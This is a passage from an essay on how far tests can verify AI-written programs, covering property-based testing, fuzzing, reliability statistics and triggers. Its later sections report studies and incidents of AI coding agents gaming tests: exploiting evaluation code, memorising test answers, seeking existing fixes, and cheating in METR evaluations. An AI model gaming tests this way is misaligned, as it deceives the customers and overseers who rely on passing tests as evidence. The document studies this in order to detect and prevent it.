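Bun ran its own tests, so a broken test runner could in principle have reported a pass. Sumner confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. The Python harness for the midpoint function avoids this problem because the eleven bytes it tests don't perform the comparison.

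Besides the tests, at least two more copies of Claude reviewed each change with instructions to find faults, and Sumner read a lot of the Rust alongside the original Zig. Security reviews and months of further testing followed before the release, which *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026) dates to August. The same tests would work unchanged on an AI-written binary, but nobody could read the binary alongside the original code.

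By July, people had found 19 faults that the translation had introduced and the tests had missed. One arose because the Zig code performed an action inside an assertion, a check that programmers add to catch mistakes. In Zig, the action ran in every build. The Rust equivalent is left out of the release build, which users get, so the action ran only in the build for developers. This mismatch can't occur if an AI writes one binary directly and people test the same file that they ship. Another fault lowered the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272. Small test projects would never reach that limit, but some real projects did.

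Some people dismissed the achievement because the AI had an oracle to check its work against. Dix replies that AI can produce and refine very complex software wherever people can build a way to verify it. That seems right, but much of the work then moves into verification. Bun was about five years old and had a large set of tests before the rewrite began, while a program without a predecessor would start with none.

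### Checking a compiler against GCC

In early 2026, 16 Claude agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler in Rust, without internet access, for just under $20,000. Carlini reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* that most of the human effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. The compiler passed 99% of most standard test suites, including one that GCC's developers use to stress-test their own compiler. The compiler is source code, but the tests checked it by running the machine code it produced, without anyone reading that machine code.

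The Linux kernel was harder to use as a test, because it either works or doesn't, and every agent got stuck on the same fault. Carlini therefore compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the kernel worked, the fault lay elsewhere. If it didn't, the harness could move some of the new compiler's files to GCC and try again until it had narrowed down the cause. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so the agents also had to search for such pairs.

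Here GCC supplied the trusted parts, and the test was whether the kernel worked. The method could also help with AI-written binaries, because pieces of machine code from different sources can work together if they follow the same conventions. It requires a trusted version of every piece, so it is better suited to replacing an existing program than to writing an entirely new one.

Two experts then examined how well the compiler worked beyond its tests. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, read the code and described it in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). Lattner found design choices that seemed aimed at passing tests, and predicted that the compiler would not generalise well beyond them. Regehr (2026) tested it with Csmith and YARPGen, two tools from Regehr's research group that generate random C programs. YARPGen can predict what each of its programs should print,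 but Csmith can't, so a tester has to compile each Csmith program with two compilers and compare the results. Someone had already reported that the new compiler produced wrong machine code for 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs.

Nearly all the faults that Regehr then found involved confusion between signed and unsigned numbers or between 32 and 64 bits, much like the midpoint function's problems. He gave Codex each failing program, cut down to a few lines, so that it could repair the compiler. After 11 repairs, about 200,000 tests with each tool found no more faults. So the compiler was closer to correct than Lattner's reading suggested, at least for the parts of C that the tools cover.

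Codex went badly wrong once, when it made a change based on a program whose behaviour the C standard leaves undefined. Two correct compilers can produce code that behaves differently for such a program, so the difference was not evidence of a fault. Regehr noticed and discarded the change.

In a later essay on oracles, Regehr calls individual test cases weak, even in large numbers, and argues that the compiler would not have had these faults if it had been tested with Csmith and YARPGen from the start.

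## What does property-based testing add?

Csmith and YARPGen generate tests only for C compilers, but tools can generate tests for almost any program. In property-based testing, the tester states a property, a rule that must hold for all inputs, and a tool generates inputs that might break it.

*QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000) describes a tool of that name for testing Haskell programs. A programmer writes each property as a short function that returns true or false. A generator, from QuickCheck's library or written by the programmer, supplies random inputs. QuickCheck tries 100 of them by default, then reports that all passed or prints the one that failed.

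Most later tools also shrink a failure, meaning they search for a simpler input that still fails. An early user, Andy Gill, added a form of shrinking to QuickCheck while developing a library in Haskell and then porting it to Java. Gill also used QuickCheck to generate inputs for the Java version and compare it with the Haskell versions.

### Generated inputs for the midpoint function

An obvious property of a midpoint is that it lies between a and b. With Hypothesis, a property-based testing library for Python, a few more lines in the earlier harness are enough to test it:

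```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

number = st.integers(min_value=0, max_value=2**32 - 1)

@given(number, number)
def test_between(a, b):
    assert min(a, b) <= midpoint(a, b) <= max(a, b)

test_between()
```

Version B passes this test on small hand-picked examples such as 13 and 6, but fails on almost half of random pairs from the whole range because they overflow. The exact share is N(N − 1)/2 of the N² possible pairs, where N is 2³². Testing ten pairs drawn uniformly therefore misses the fault about once in 1,024 runs, and testing 100 pairs practically never misses it.

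Every overflow breaks the property because it makes version B's answer 2³¹ too low. The true midpoint is always less than 2³¹ above the smaller input, so that answer falls below both inputs.

The range matters more than the number of pairs. Version B would pass tests on a million pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 20. Claessen and Hughes's first example of a generator also draws negative numbers, with a range from −20 to 20.

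Suppose the first failing pair is 3,000,000,000 and 2,500,000,000, for which version B returns 602,516,352. The cause is hard to see from those numbers. A shrinking tool can lower the second number to 1,294,967,296, the smallest value that still fails. If it also tries subtracting from one number and adding the same amount to the other, it can reach a = 4,294,967,295 and b = 1, where version B returns 0. With b = 0, the answer is correct. An engineer would suspect overflow at once because the failure begins when the sum reaches 2³².

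### Wrong programs that satisfy a property

The three bytes `89 F8 C3` copy a into eax and return it. This program is useless as a midpoint function, but its answer always lies between a and b, so it would pass `test_between` on every possible pair.

A second property, that swapping a and b should not change the answer, exposes it. Version B satisfies this property because addition gives the same result in either order. A third property mirrors the inputs by replacing each x with 2³² − 1 − x, which turns small numbers into large ones. The old and new answers should add up to 2³² − 1, or to one less if both were rounded down.

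| What the function returns | Answer lies between a and b | Swapping a and b changes nothing | Mirrored inputs give a mirrored answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A's answer | holds | holds | holds |
| Version B's answer | fails | holds | fails |
| a AND b (the slip with 03 F8) | fails | holds | fails |
| a | holds | fails | holds |
| The smaller of a and b | holds | holds | fails |

The mirror property catches the error in version B even when the generator draws only small numbers. For 13 and 6, version B correctly returns 9. For the mirrored inputs, 4,294,967,282 and 4,294,967,289, it returns 2,147,483,637, about half the correct value.

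A wrong program can still satisfy all three properties on nearly every pair. For example, it could return the smaller number when a + b is below 2³² − 1 and the larger number when a + b is above it. The complete rule from the previous section, `0 <= a + b - 2*m <= 1`, would catch this error, but most programs need several partial rules instead.

The easiest properties to write are usually limits on the answer, such as that it must lie between a and b. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an AI agent that found a fault this way in NumPy, the main numerical library for Python. A function that should never return a negative number sometimes did, because of rounding errors.

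Round trips are another common kind of property. For example, a document should be unchanged after a program saves it and opens it again. Testing this catches many faults in code that reads and writes files, but a program that makes matching mistakes in saving and opening will still pass.

A property can also require code to agree with a reference implementation, often called a model. *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from cronie, which runs jobs on Linux at set times. An AI agent wrote a 92-line Python model based on cronie's manual and compared its schedules with those of a cronie program. For a job due every second day of the week from Sunday, the cronie program also listed midnight on Monday.

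Testing a relation between outputs is useful when nobody knows the right output, as with the mirrored midpoints. Naziri and colleagues' agent checked that a language model's response did not depend on the other requests the software was handling. A similar test would suit the inference engines that Gemini and Claude wrote in hexadecimal, if those engines handle several requests together.

Some faults appear only after a sequence of operations. For a program that stores a list, a tool can generate random additions and deletions and check the contents after each one. Claessen and Hughes published a follow-up in 2002 on testing such programs. Even the midpoint function could need this kind of test. If an AI's version kept a counter in memory and gave a wrong answer on every thousandth call, the fault would never appear in a harness that restarted the function for each pair of inputs.

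### Inputs that reach the fault

Uniform random numbers work well against version B but badly against a fault at a single value. Suppose a midpoint function is wrong only when a is 0. A uniform generator draws 0 about once in 4.3 billion attempts, so a test that tries 100 pairs per run would find the fault in about one run in 43 million.

Such faults are common at the edges of a range, where a program may stop one step too early or run out of space. Good generators therefore produce zero, the largest allowed value, empty lists and repeated items much more often than uniform random sampling would. Hypothesis does this by default, and a tester who knows the program can add other values, such as 2³¹.

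Generators can also waste most of their attempts. Claessen and Hughes tested a function that inserts an item into an ordered list, and QuickCheck discarded the random lists that weren't in order. Longer lists are rarely in order by chance, so 43% of the remaining cases were empty lists. In another experiment, over 95% of the relevant cases were of one easy type. They warned that passing many trivial tests creates a "false sense of security", and they recommended building valid inputs directly.

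A tester may not know a program's own limits, such as Bun's limit of 270,272 long file names. Coverage-guided fuzzing can help by recording which parts of the code each input reaches as the program runs. When an input reaches a new part, the fuzzer keeps that input and makes random changes to it, which may lead to more new parts.

For example, a program might check that a file starts with three particular bytes, one byte at a time, and reject it if any is wrong. A random file passes all three checks about once in 16.8 million attempts. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps a file once its first byte is correct, then varies that file to find the second. Each byte has only 256 possible values, so the fuzzer will probably need only thousands of attempts.

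Usually a compiler adds the instructions that record coverage. Without source code, a fuzzer such as the free AFL++ can run the binary in an emulator and record each jump. This doesn't require variable names or compiler conventions, so it should work on AI-written binaries too. An instruction that compares four bytes at once is harder to get past, because matching three bytes produces the same coverage as matching none. Some fuzzers address this by recording how much of each comparison matched.

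Coverage doesn't help test the midpoint function. The function has no branches, so the pair 7 and 7 runs every instruction in version B and still passes. A fuzzer also needs an oracle to detect much besides crashes and endless loops. In Naziri and colleagues' tests of the compilers GCC and Clang, two specialised fuzzers found 23 and 4 crashes. The property-testing agent found 4 others, but most of the bugs it found across all the programs were wrong results, and detecting those requires a property.

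### Testing Cedar against a readable model

*How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, 2024) describes how Amazon combined these methods. Cedar is a language for rules about who may do what in an application, so a mistake in the engine that applies the rules could give someone access they shouldn't have. The team wrote the engine in Rust and a readable model of its main parts in Lean, a language that supports proofs about programs. The model has 1,673 lines, compared with 11,579 for the corresponding Rust code. It was also fast enough for heavy testing, typically taking 6 microseconds to make a decision, while the Rust code took 10.

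The tests gave both programs the same random rules, data and requests. The generator first picked which kinds of users and documents would exist, then created matching data, and finally wrote rules about them. If it had made these independently, most rules would have referred to users or documents that didn't exist, and the tests would mainly have checked error messages. The team also used a looser generator, hoping coverage guidance would steer it towards sensible rules. This worked less well than expected, so they kept both generators.

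Each test ran for six hours a day, and most tried millions of inputs. They found 21 bugs. Ten came from comparisons with the model, eight from having Cedar print a rule and read it back, and three from checking that approved rules never caused certain errors. Sometimes the mistake was in the model, which in one case rejected a valid internet address that the Rust code accepted. In another case, the two programs measured the length of a text differently, and the team eventually removed the feature because it confused users.

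The tests missed other bugs. Cedar's validator, which checks rules before use, could run forever on certain inputs that the generators were extremely unlikely to produce. The team found it while trying to prove that the validator always finishes. The tests also missed crashes on malformed rules, because the generators produced only well-formed ones. Even when the tests ran every line of code, 35.5% of the conditions from one generator were just "true" or "false". A new generator reduced that share to 9.7%.

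People wrote Cedar's code in Rust, but the same comparison would work on an AI-written binary.

### Agents that hunt for bugs

Property-based testing has been less common than example tests, partly because useful properties are hard to think of. Maaz and colleagues gave this job to an agent that used Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model. The agent read a Python module, proposed properties, wrote and ran the tests, and decided whether each failure was a real bug. Across 933 modules from 100 packages, it produced 984 bug reports for about $5,500.

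Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, drawn from the 80% that Claude had rated highest. They judged 28 to be real bugs and 16 to be worth reporting. Their initial judgements often differed, so these figures are rough. Of the 21 reports with a perfect score under a later rating scheme, 18 were real bugs. The team reported five bugs, and the packages' maintainers accepted three fixes, including the one for NumPy.

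Many false alarms came from misunderstanding what the programmers intended. The agent assumed that LookupDict, an object in the requests package, should behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, but its maintainer had never intended that. In another package, a function that calculates the date of Easter sometimes returned a day that wasn't a Sunday. The team reported this, and the maintainers replied that it was intentional because the function supports different calendars.

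The agent relied on names, comments and the code that called each function. A binary offers much less of this information, so someone would have to supply a specification. Naziri and colleagues found that good documentation can provide much of that specification. When they ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten large programs, the documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests.

For six of these programs, including GCC and the database PostgreSQL, the tests ran a finished program and read its output, much as they would for an AI-written binary. Each harness took about 30 minutes to write. But the agent could also read the programs' source code, so it might do worse with only a binary.

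The researchers submitted 180 bug reports from all ten programs. Of these, 44 were duplicates of reports that other people had made after the model's training data ended. Maintainers had confirmed 65 of the other 136, rejected 3, and not yet answered the rest.

False alarms were common before people sorted the failures. Two of the researchers examined 30 randomly chosen test failures from the agent and found that 9 were real bugs. The rest came from mistaken expectations, some of them about behaviour that the documentation didn't specify. Claessen and Hughes saw a similar pattern in 2000, when the errors they found were split about evenly among the program, the specification and the test-data generator. A wrong specification is still worth finding, because it shows that someone has misunderstood the program.

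Agents can also build the generators. *Ephyra* (Keles, 2026) reports 349 bugs in 14 systems, including two more in Cedar. In one experiment, agents worked on five programs for about eight hours and found 80 bugs for a total of $330. Three of the programs were Rust rewrites of older tools such as Git, and the tests compared each rewrite with the original.

Keles used scores such as code coverage to improve the generators, but an agent could raise a score without making its tests better at finding bugs. Preventing this is still an open problem.

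### Do property tests find more than examples?

In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 small Python functions with known faults. The functions were reference solutions from a benchmark, not code written by AI. Each kind exposed faults in 11 of the functions, and together they exposed faults in 13.

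One function was wrong for zero and negative numbers. The example tests tried both, but the property tests missed the fault because their generator started at 1. Another function was correct but far too slow for large inputs. The property tests exposed this by trying inputs up to 100, while the example tests stopped at 35. Before comparing the results, the researchers removed 7 of 146 property tests and 48 of 468 example tests because the tests themselves were wrong. People who can't read the program would have trouble telling mistakes in the tests from faults in the program.

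A larger comparison, *PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026), used 365 faults planted in 40 Python libraries. AI proposed the faults, and people reviewed them and chose ones that the libraries' own tests missed but property tests could find. AI agents read the documentation and wrote tests. They were first given an open-ended request, which led them to write example-based tests, and were then told to use Hypothesis.

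Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 76.7% of the faults with examples and 83.4% with properties, the best result of any model. Grok 4.1 Fast did worse with properties, falling from 50.1% to 42.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 gained the most, rising from 39.3% to 81.2%, but most of that gain probably came from testing more thoroughly. It usually stopped after finding one fault under the open-ended request, whereas the instructions for property tests required it to cover the whole specification.

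Jing and colleagues also looked at why tests missed faults. Of the failed example tests they sampled, 59% had a wrong expected answer and 32% used too few or too specific inputs. Among the failed property tests, 31% discarded the inputs that would have exposed the fault, and another 31% drew numbers from too narrow a range. Adding Sonnet's example tests to its property tests raised the share of faults reliably found from 86.8% to 95.1%. It therefore makes sense to test a binary with both a few examples that the customer has checked and properties to cover the inputs that nobody thought of.

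### Telling the AI which rule it broke

A failed property can also help an AI repair its code. In *PGS*, He, Chen and colleagues (2025) had one AI agent write a program and another write properties and test inputs for it. The second agent discarded any property that contradicted the few examples supplied with the task. When the program failed, the second agent sent the first agent the shortest failing input and the property that the program had violated. The first agent could make up to five repairs.

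On hard programming-contest problems, He and colleagues compared two ways of describing the same failure. Reporting the input, the wrong output and the expected output raised the success rate from 28.1% to 32.0% after one repair, while describing the failure as a broken property raised it to 36.2%. On easier contest problems, the shortest failing input raised the success rate by 13.2 percentage points, compared with 9.1 for the longest.

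The complete system repaired 1.4 to 1.6 times as many faulty programs as the strongest competing methods. With one version of the model DeepSeek-R1, it raised the success rate on contest problems from 64.4% to 76.5%. This may be partly because checking an answer is easier than producing it. On 100 problems, the same model wrote a correct program 63% of the time but checked programs correctly 87% of the time.

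The system inserted its checks directly into the programs' source code. A harness could make many of the same checks on a binary from outside. An AI repairing version B would probably benefit from learning that the inputs 4294967295 and 1 gave an answer smaller than both.

The properties still missed many faults. In one experiment, 25.3% of the first programs gave wrong answers without crashing. After the system added its property checks, 12.6% still gave wrong answers but passed every check.

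## How much does passing the tests prove?

When a program passes all its tests, simple arithmetic gives an upper limit on how often it is likely to fail in use. That limit is valid only if nobody shaped the program to fit those particular tests. An AI that writes code usually keeps changing it until the tests pass, so a long run of passes can be much weaker evidence of reliability than the calculation implies.

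### Trying every input

The midpoint function takes two 32-bit numbers, so there are 2⁶⁴ possible pairs, or about 18 billion billion. One computer testing a billion pairs a second would need about 585 years to test them all.

| Inputs | Possible combinations | Time at a billion tests a second |
|---|---|---|
| Two 8-bit numbers | 65,536 | 0.07 milliseconds |
| Two 16-bit numbers | 4.3 billion | 4.3 seconds |
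| Two 32-bit numbers | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 585 years |
| Three 32-bit numbers | 7.9 × 10²⁸ | 2.5 trillion years |

Ten thousand such computers could test the midpoint function on every pair of inputs in about three weeks. If the function took one more 32-bit input, they would need about 250 million years.

A complete test is easy when the inputs are small. At perhaps a million calls a second, the Python harness could try every pair of 16-bit numbers in 72 minutes. Nobody would then need to read the code to know what the function returns, as long as its answer depends only on the two numbers and not, say, on a count of earlier calls.

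A few programs have such a regular structure that a small set of tests covers every input. A sorting network is a fixed list of steps, each of which compares the items in two given positions and swaps them if the larger one comes first. According to the zero-one principle, a network that sorts every list of zeros and ones will sort every list. There are 2¹⁶ lists of 16 zeros and ones, so 65,536 tests are enough to prove that a 16-item network works, although 16 different items can arrive in about 21 trillion orders.

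To see why, suppose a network fails on some list of numbers by putting a 9 ahead of a 4. We can replace every number that is 9 or more with 1 and every smaller number with 0, then run the network again. The replacement never reverses the order of two numbers, so each step moves the ones and zeros as it moved the originals. (If two numbers have become equal, swapping them makes no difference.) A 1 now comes out where the 9 did, ahead of a 0 where the 4 did. Any network that fails on some list therefore also fails on a list of zeros and ones.

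The principle applies only if the program performs the same comparisons in the same order whatever the data, and does nothing else. Many common sorting methods don't qualify because they choose each comparison based on the result of the last one. A network with an extra instruction that spoils the answer whenever the first item is 77 doesn't qualify either, but it would pass all 65,536 tests. The tests therefore amount to a proof only if someone has first established from the binary's instructions that it is a sorting network.

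### What a sample of passes can show

For most programs, testers can try only a sample of the possible inputs. If a program fails on a share p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent random tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n. If a program passes all of 100 tests, for example, a failure rate above 3% is implausible, because a program that bad would have had less than a 5% chance of doing so. Statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

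Even if the 15 inputs that ACCLAIM tried on each rewritten program had been a random sample, passing all of them would only show, with 95% confidence, that the program fails on less than 18% of inputs. Regehr's final 200,000 tests of the Claude-written compiler found no failures, which gives a much lower bound of about one failure in 67,000 programs of the kind that each test-generation tool produces.

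This bound applies only to inputs drawn as they occur in real use. A million passes for version B on pairs of list positions would justify concluding that it fails on fewer than 3 in a million such pairs, but would provide no evidence about pairs that add up to 2³² or more. Attackers choose inputs on purpose, so a low failure rate on typical inputs offers little security.

Testing can't practically establish very high reliability. To support a target of one failure in 10⁹ hours, a tester would need about 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running side by side would still take 340 years. In 1993 the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs. They didn't think that running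 several separately written versions would solve this, because the calculation of their combined reliability assumes that the versions fail independently.

Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, similarly found that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore, of the British defence laboratory Dstl, is somewhat more hopeful. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argues that engineers can put a number on reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all, and that they may miss chances to reduce risk if they just follow a standard.

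A modest bound on the failure rate is enough for a lot of software. Bounding it at one failure in a million takes three million passing tests, which a harness that makes a million calls a second can run in three seconds.

### Triggers

A trigger is a rare input that makes a program behave differently than it does on other inputs. Suppose an AI writes a midpoint function that is correct on every pair except 2,718,281,828 and 3,141,592,653, for which it returns zero. A trillion random tests have about a 5 in 100 million chance of including that pair.

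The 3/n bound is still correct here, since the function fails on only one pair in 2⁶⁴. One such failure may not matter when computing a midpoint. But if a program that decides who can open a bank account's records fails on a single input, anyone who knows that input can use it as often as they like.

Triggers also arise by accident, as with Bun's limit on long file names. Testing boundary values and coverage-guided fuzzing can find many of these accidental triggers. These methods help less if somebody chose the trigger value to be hard to guess, and people then have to look for it in the code itself.

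### Faults behind correct answers

Some faults never show up in a program's answers. Suppose a program checks an eight-byte password one byte at a time and stops at the first wrong byte. It accepts the correct password and rejects all others, but it takes slightly longer when more of the leading bytes are correct. An attacker who can measure the time can find the password one byte at a time, in at most 8 × 256 = 2,048 guesses instead of up to 2⁶⁴.

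Memory damage can also go unnoticed when a test checks only a function's answers. If the function writes one number past the end of its block of memory, every test passes as long as nothing else is using that address. In a larger program, the same address might hold a customer's balance, which the function would overwrite.

Passing tests also proves less when a program does several things at once. Suppose two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, each add 1 to a shared counter by reading it, adding 1 and writing the result back. These six steps can interleave in 20 ways, and the total is right in only the two where one thread finishes before the other begins. But each thread takes a few billionths of a second, so the threads rarely overlap and the test nearly always passes. Even trying every input once would not prove the program correct, since the same input can give a different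 answer the next time.

### Programs selected for passing

A program that fails on 5% of inputs has about a 0.6% chance of passing 100 random tests. But if an AI writes a thousand such programs, six will pass on average, and the AI can hand over one of those. The customer then receives a program that passed all 100 tests and fails on 5% of inputs, even though the formula gives an upper bound of 3% on its failure rate.

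The formula is useless if the AI can read the tests, because a program that stores the 100 expected answers passes every test and can still be wrong on every other input.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading visible tests can be. Coding agents were given 30 large tasks, from a reader for a common data format to an operating system kernel. Each task came with a specification and, on average, 59 visible tests, which checked features one at a time. Another 93 tests, hidden from the agents, combined the same features the way a user would. For a database, the visible tests might check grouping and filtering separately, while a hidden test might use both in one query.

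Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests. On the hidden tests, the pass rate for agents using Claude Code was 43 to 48 percentage points lower. Stronger models had smaller gaps, and giving the agents more attempts did not reliably help.

The gap between visible and hidden test scores tended to grow with program size. On tasks that took fewer than 10,000 lines of code, the largest gap was 21 points. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, where a program passed every visible test and no hidden one. The 90th-percentile gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one extreme case, an agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorised the test inputs.

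Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming. That seems too strong, because an agent can build features that work separately and then make a mistake in joining them. The customer still gets a broken program, but the agent hasn't gamed the tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not alone evidence of reward hacking, which means satisfying a measure of success without doing the task.

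The SpecBench programs were source code, but the tests ran them from outside, so the gap should also appear in binaries of similar complexity. A reviewer would probably notice 2,900 lines of stored answers in source code, but in a binary the same table would look like any other data.

### How often AI systems game tests

Test gaming means passing tests without doing the intended task. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written GPU kernels that ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary ones. Outsiders soon found that some of the speed-ups were false, and Sakana acknowledged that the system had exploited a weakness in the company's evaluation code to avoid the correctness check. Contests like Fateev's also judge programs by their speed, so they could be gamed in a similar way.

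*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming directly by changing the tests of existing coding tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. For instance, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test requires the function to classify 7 as not prime. The agents are told to follow the instructions and report bad tests, so they can pass only by gaming.

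On tasks from large software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the versions in which one expected result was wrong, and 54% of the versions in which two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with one wrong expected result, it passed only 2.9%.

Zhong and colleagues also tried several remedies:

| Remedy | Effect on test gaming |
|---|---|
| Stricter instructions, short puzzles | GPT-5 fell from 92% to 1%, o3 from over 85% to 33% |
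| Stricter instructions, large projects | GPT-5 fell from 66% to 54% |
| Permission to stop and ask for a person | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, with much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Tests that the agent can read but not change | Helped most with models that mainly edited the tests |
| Tests that the agent cannot see | Fell almost to zero, but honest performance also dropped |

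AI monitors that read a record of the agent's work caught 86% to 89% of the gaming on short puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on large projects. Letting the agent stop seems the easiest remedy, and it suits the midpoint function well. If the customer's tests include both −2 and large unsigned numbers, no function can pass them all, so the agent should ask which the customer meant.

These were 2025 models facing impossible tasks. Other benchmarks give very different rates, mainly because they offer different opportunities to cheat. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), the rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

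*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine newer agents tasks in ten areas, including mathematics, writing and software. Each task looked possible and contained a planted opportunity to cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest overall cheating rate, 11%, and Grok 4.7 the highest, 78%. In the software tasks, the agents had to repair a fault from its description, and cheating meant looking for the existing repair in the project's history. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never did this, while Kimi K3 did it in 53% of the software tasks.

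GPT-6 Sol's overall cheating rate was nonetheless 72%, so good behaviour in one kind of task doesn't reliably predict good behaviour in another. Similarly, Phan and colleagues say a low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities to cheat that they had planted. Reminders to work honestly often reduced cheating substantially, but Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more after one of them.

Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave agents 20 tasks from Linux and two other large projects, in an environment that did not contain the answers. Nearly every model tried to find the answers anyway, often on the hardest problems but rarely on the easier ones. Gui suspects that models learn to do this in training environments that contain the answers. If so, AI-written machine code is worrying, because machine code is harder to write than C and agents would get stuck more often.

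Gaming the tests can also make a measurement of ability unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it half the time. When it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run in the same setup. The evaluation had over 100 coding tasks, and METR normally counts cheating as failure, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The estimate was 11.3 hours with cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours with it counted as success. METR considered neither figure reliable, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

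METR could at least inspect what the model had done. Thaman, who built the *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that the model wrote out a rationale in its reasoning in 72% of gaming episodes, according to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). A customer who receives only a finished binary has no record of the model's actions or reasoning, so it would be sensible to ask for one along with the tests.

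### Passing tests and being right

Tests can accept wrong code or reject correct code, and widely used ones often do. SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI abandoned in February 2026, consists of 500 repairs to real Python projects. OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious problems in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, a name the task description never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour the description hadn't requested.

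OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Overly strict tests were again one of the main problems, but human reviewers also judged that the tests for 9.4% of tasks checked too little, so an incomplete repair could pass.

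A binary avoids only one of these problems. Tests that run it from outside can't depend on a function's name, because the binary may not contain that name.

Even when the tests are sound, people may reject a program that passes them. In a study published in March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of three Python projects to review 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. METR adjusted this figure for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged.

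The models dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments. Some objections were about style and project rules, which don't apply to a binary. Others were that a change didn't solve the problem or broke something else, and those apply to a binary too.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, is meant to measure whether a maintainer would accept a change. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report that more than 20 maintainers wrote the tests and other criteria, each spending over 40 hours per task. Some criteria are blockers, and a change that fails any of them scores zero. To look for gaps in the criteria, each task's author also tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong solution.

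In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. It sent only the first line of each long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The output was exactly right, but the change failed the maintainer's criteria because the lines of a long warning would be separated if someone later redirected the function's output. No test of the current output could detect this weakness. The weakness might not matter in a binary that an AI rewrites from scratch each time, though somebody would then have to retest the whole binary.

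Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, released a harder version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), in late October. It puts more weight on thoroughness. For example, if the request describes a fault in one part of a program and a similar part has the same fault, the AI should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 came first at launch with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The scores also cover design, so they do not mean that more than half of the programs gave wrong answers.

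*DevIntent* (2026), a much smaller experiment with 49 short programming problems, looked only at behaviour that the request left open. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 passed the stated tests 94.3% and 92.7% of the time, but their programs violated the developer's unstated intent on 54.5% and 63.5% of the problems. One person decided what the intent was, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

### Hidden tests and how they wear out

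Hidden tests give a more accurate score because the AI writing the code cannot see them and so cannot store the answers. MirrorCode, a benchmark from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, uses them to judge whether an AI can rebuild a program without its source code. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, a rebuilt program must reproduce the original's output exactly. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 56% of the tasks in mid-2026. Programs that fell short typically still passed 90% or more of the tests, so a program can pass most of its tests and still not do its job.

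Hidden tests lose value each time someone uses them to choose between programs. The AI that wrote a thousand faulty midpoint functions needed only to learn which one had passed, not to see the tests. If the AI learns nothing else, the tests lose value slowly. With up to k attempts, the chance that some program with failure rate p passes all n tests is at most k(1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about ln(20k)/n. This is the familiar 3/n for one attempt and about 10/n for a thousand, so a tester can make up for a thousand attempts by running a little over three times as many tests.

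Tests lose their value as evidence much faster if the tester reveals which ones failed, and a test can no longer serve as evidence once the AI has seen its input and the right answer. Yet He and colleagues found that an AI repairs its code better when it receives a failing input and the rule the code broke. A tester can therefore keep two sets of tests, one to help the AI repair the program and another to judge the result.

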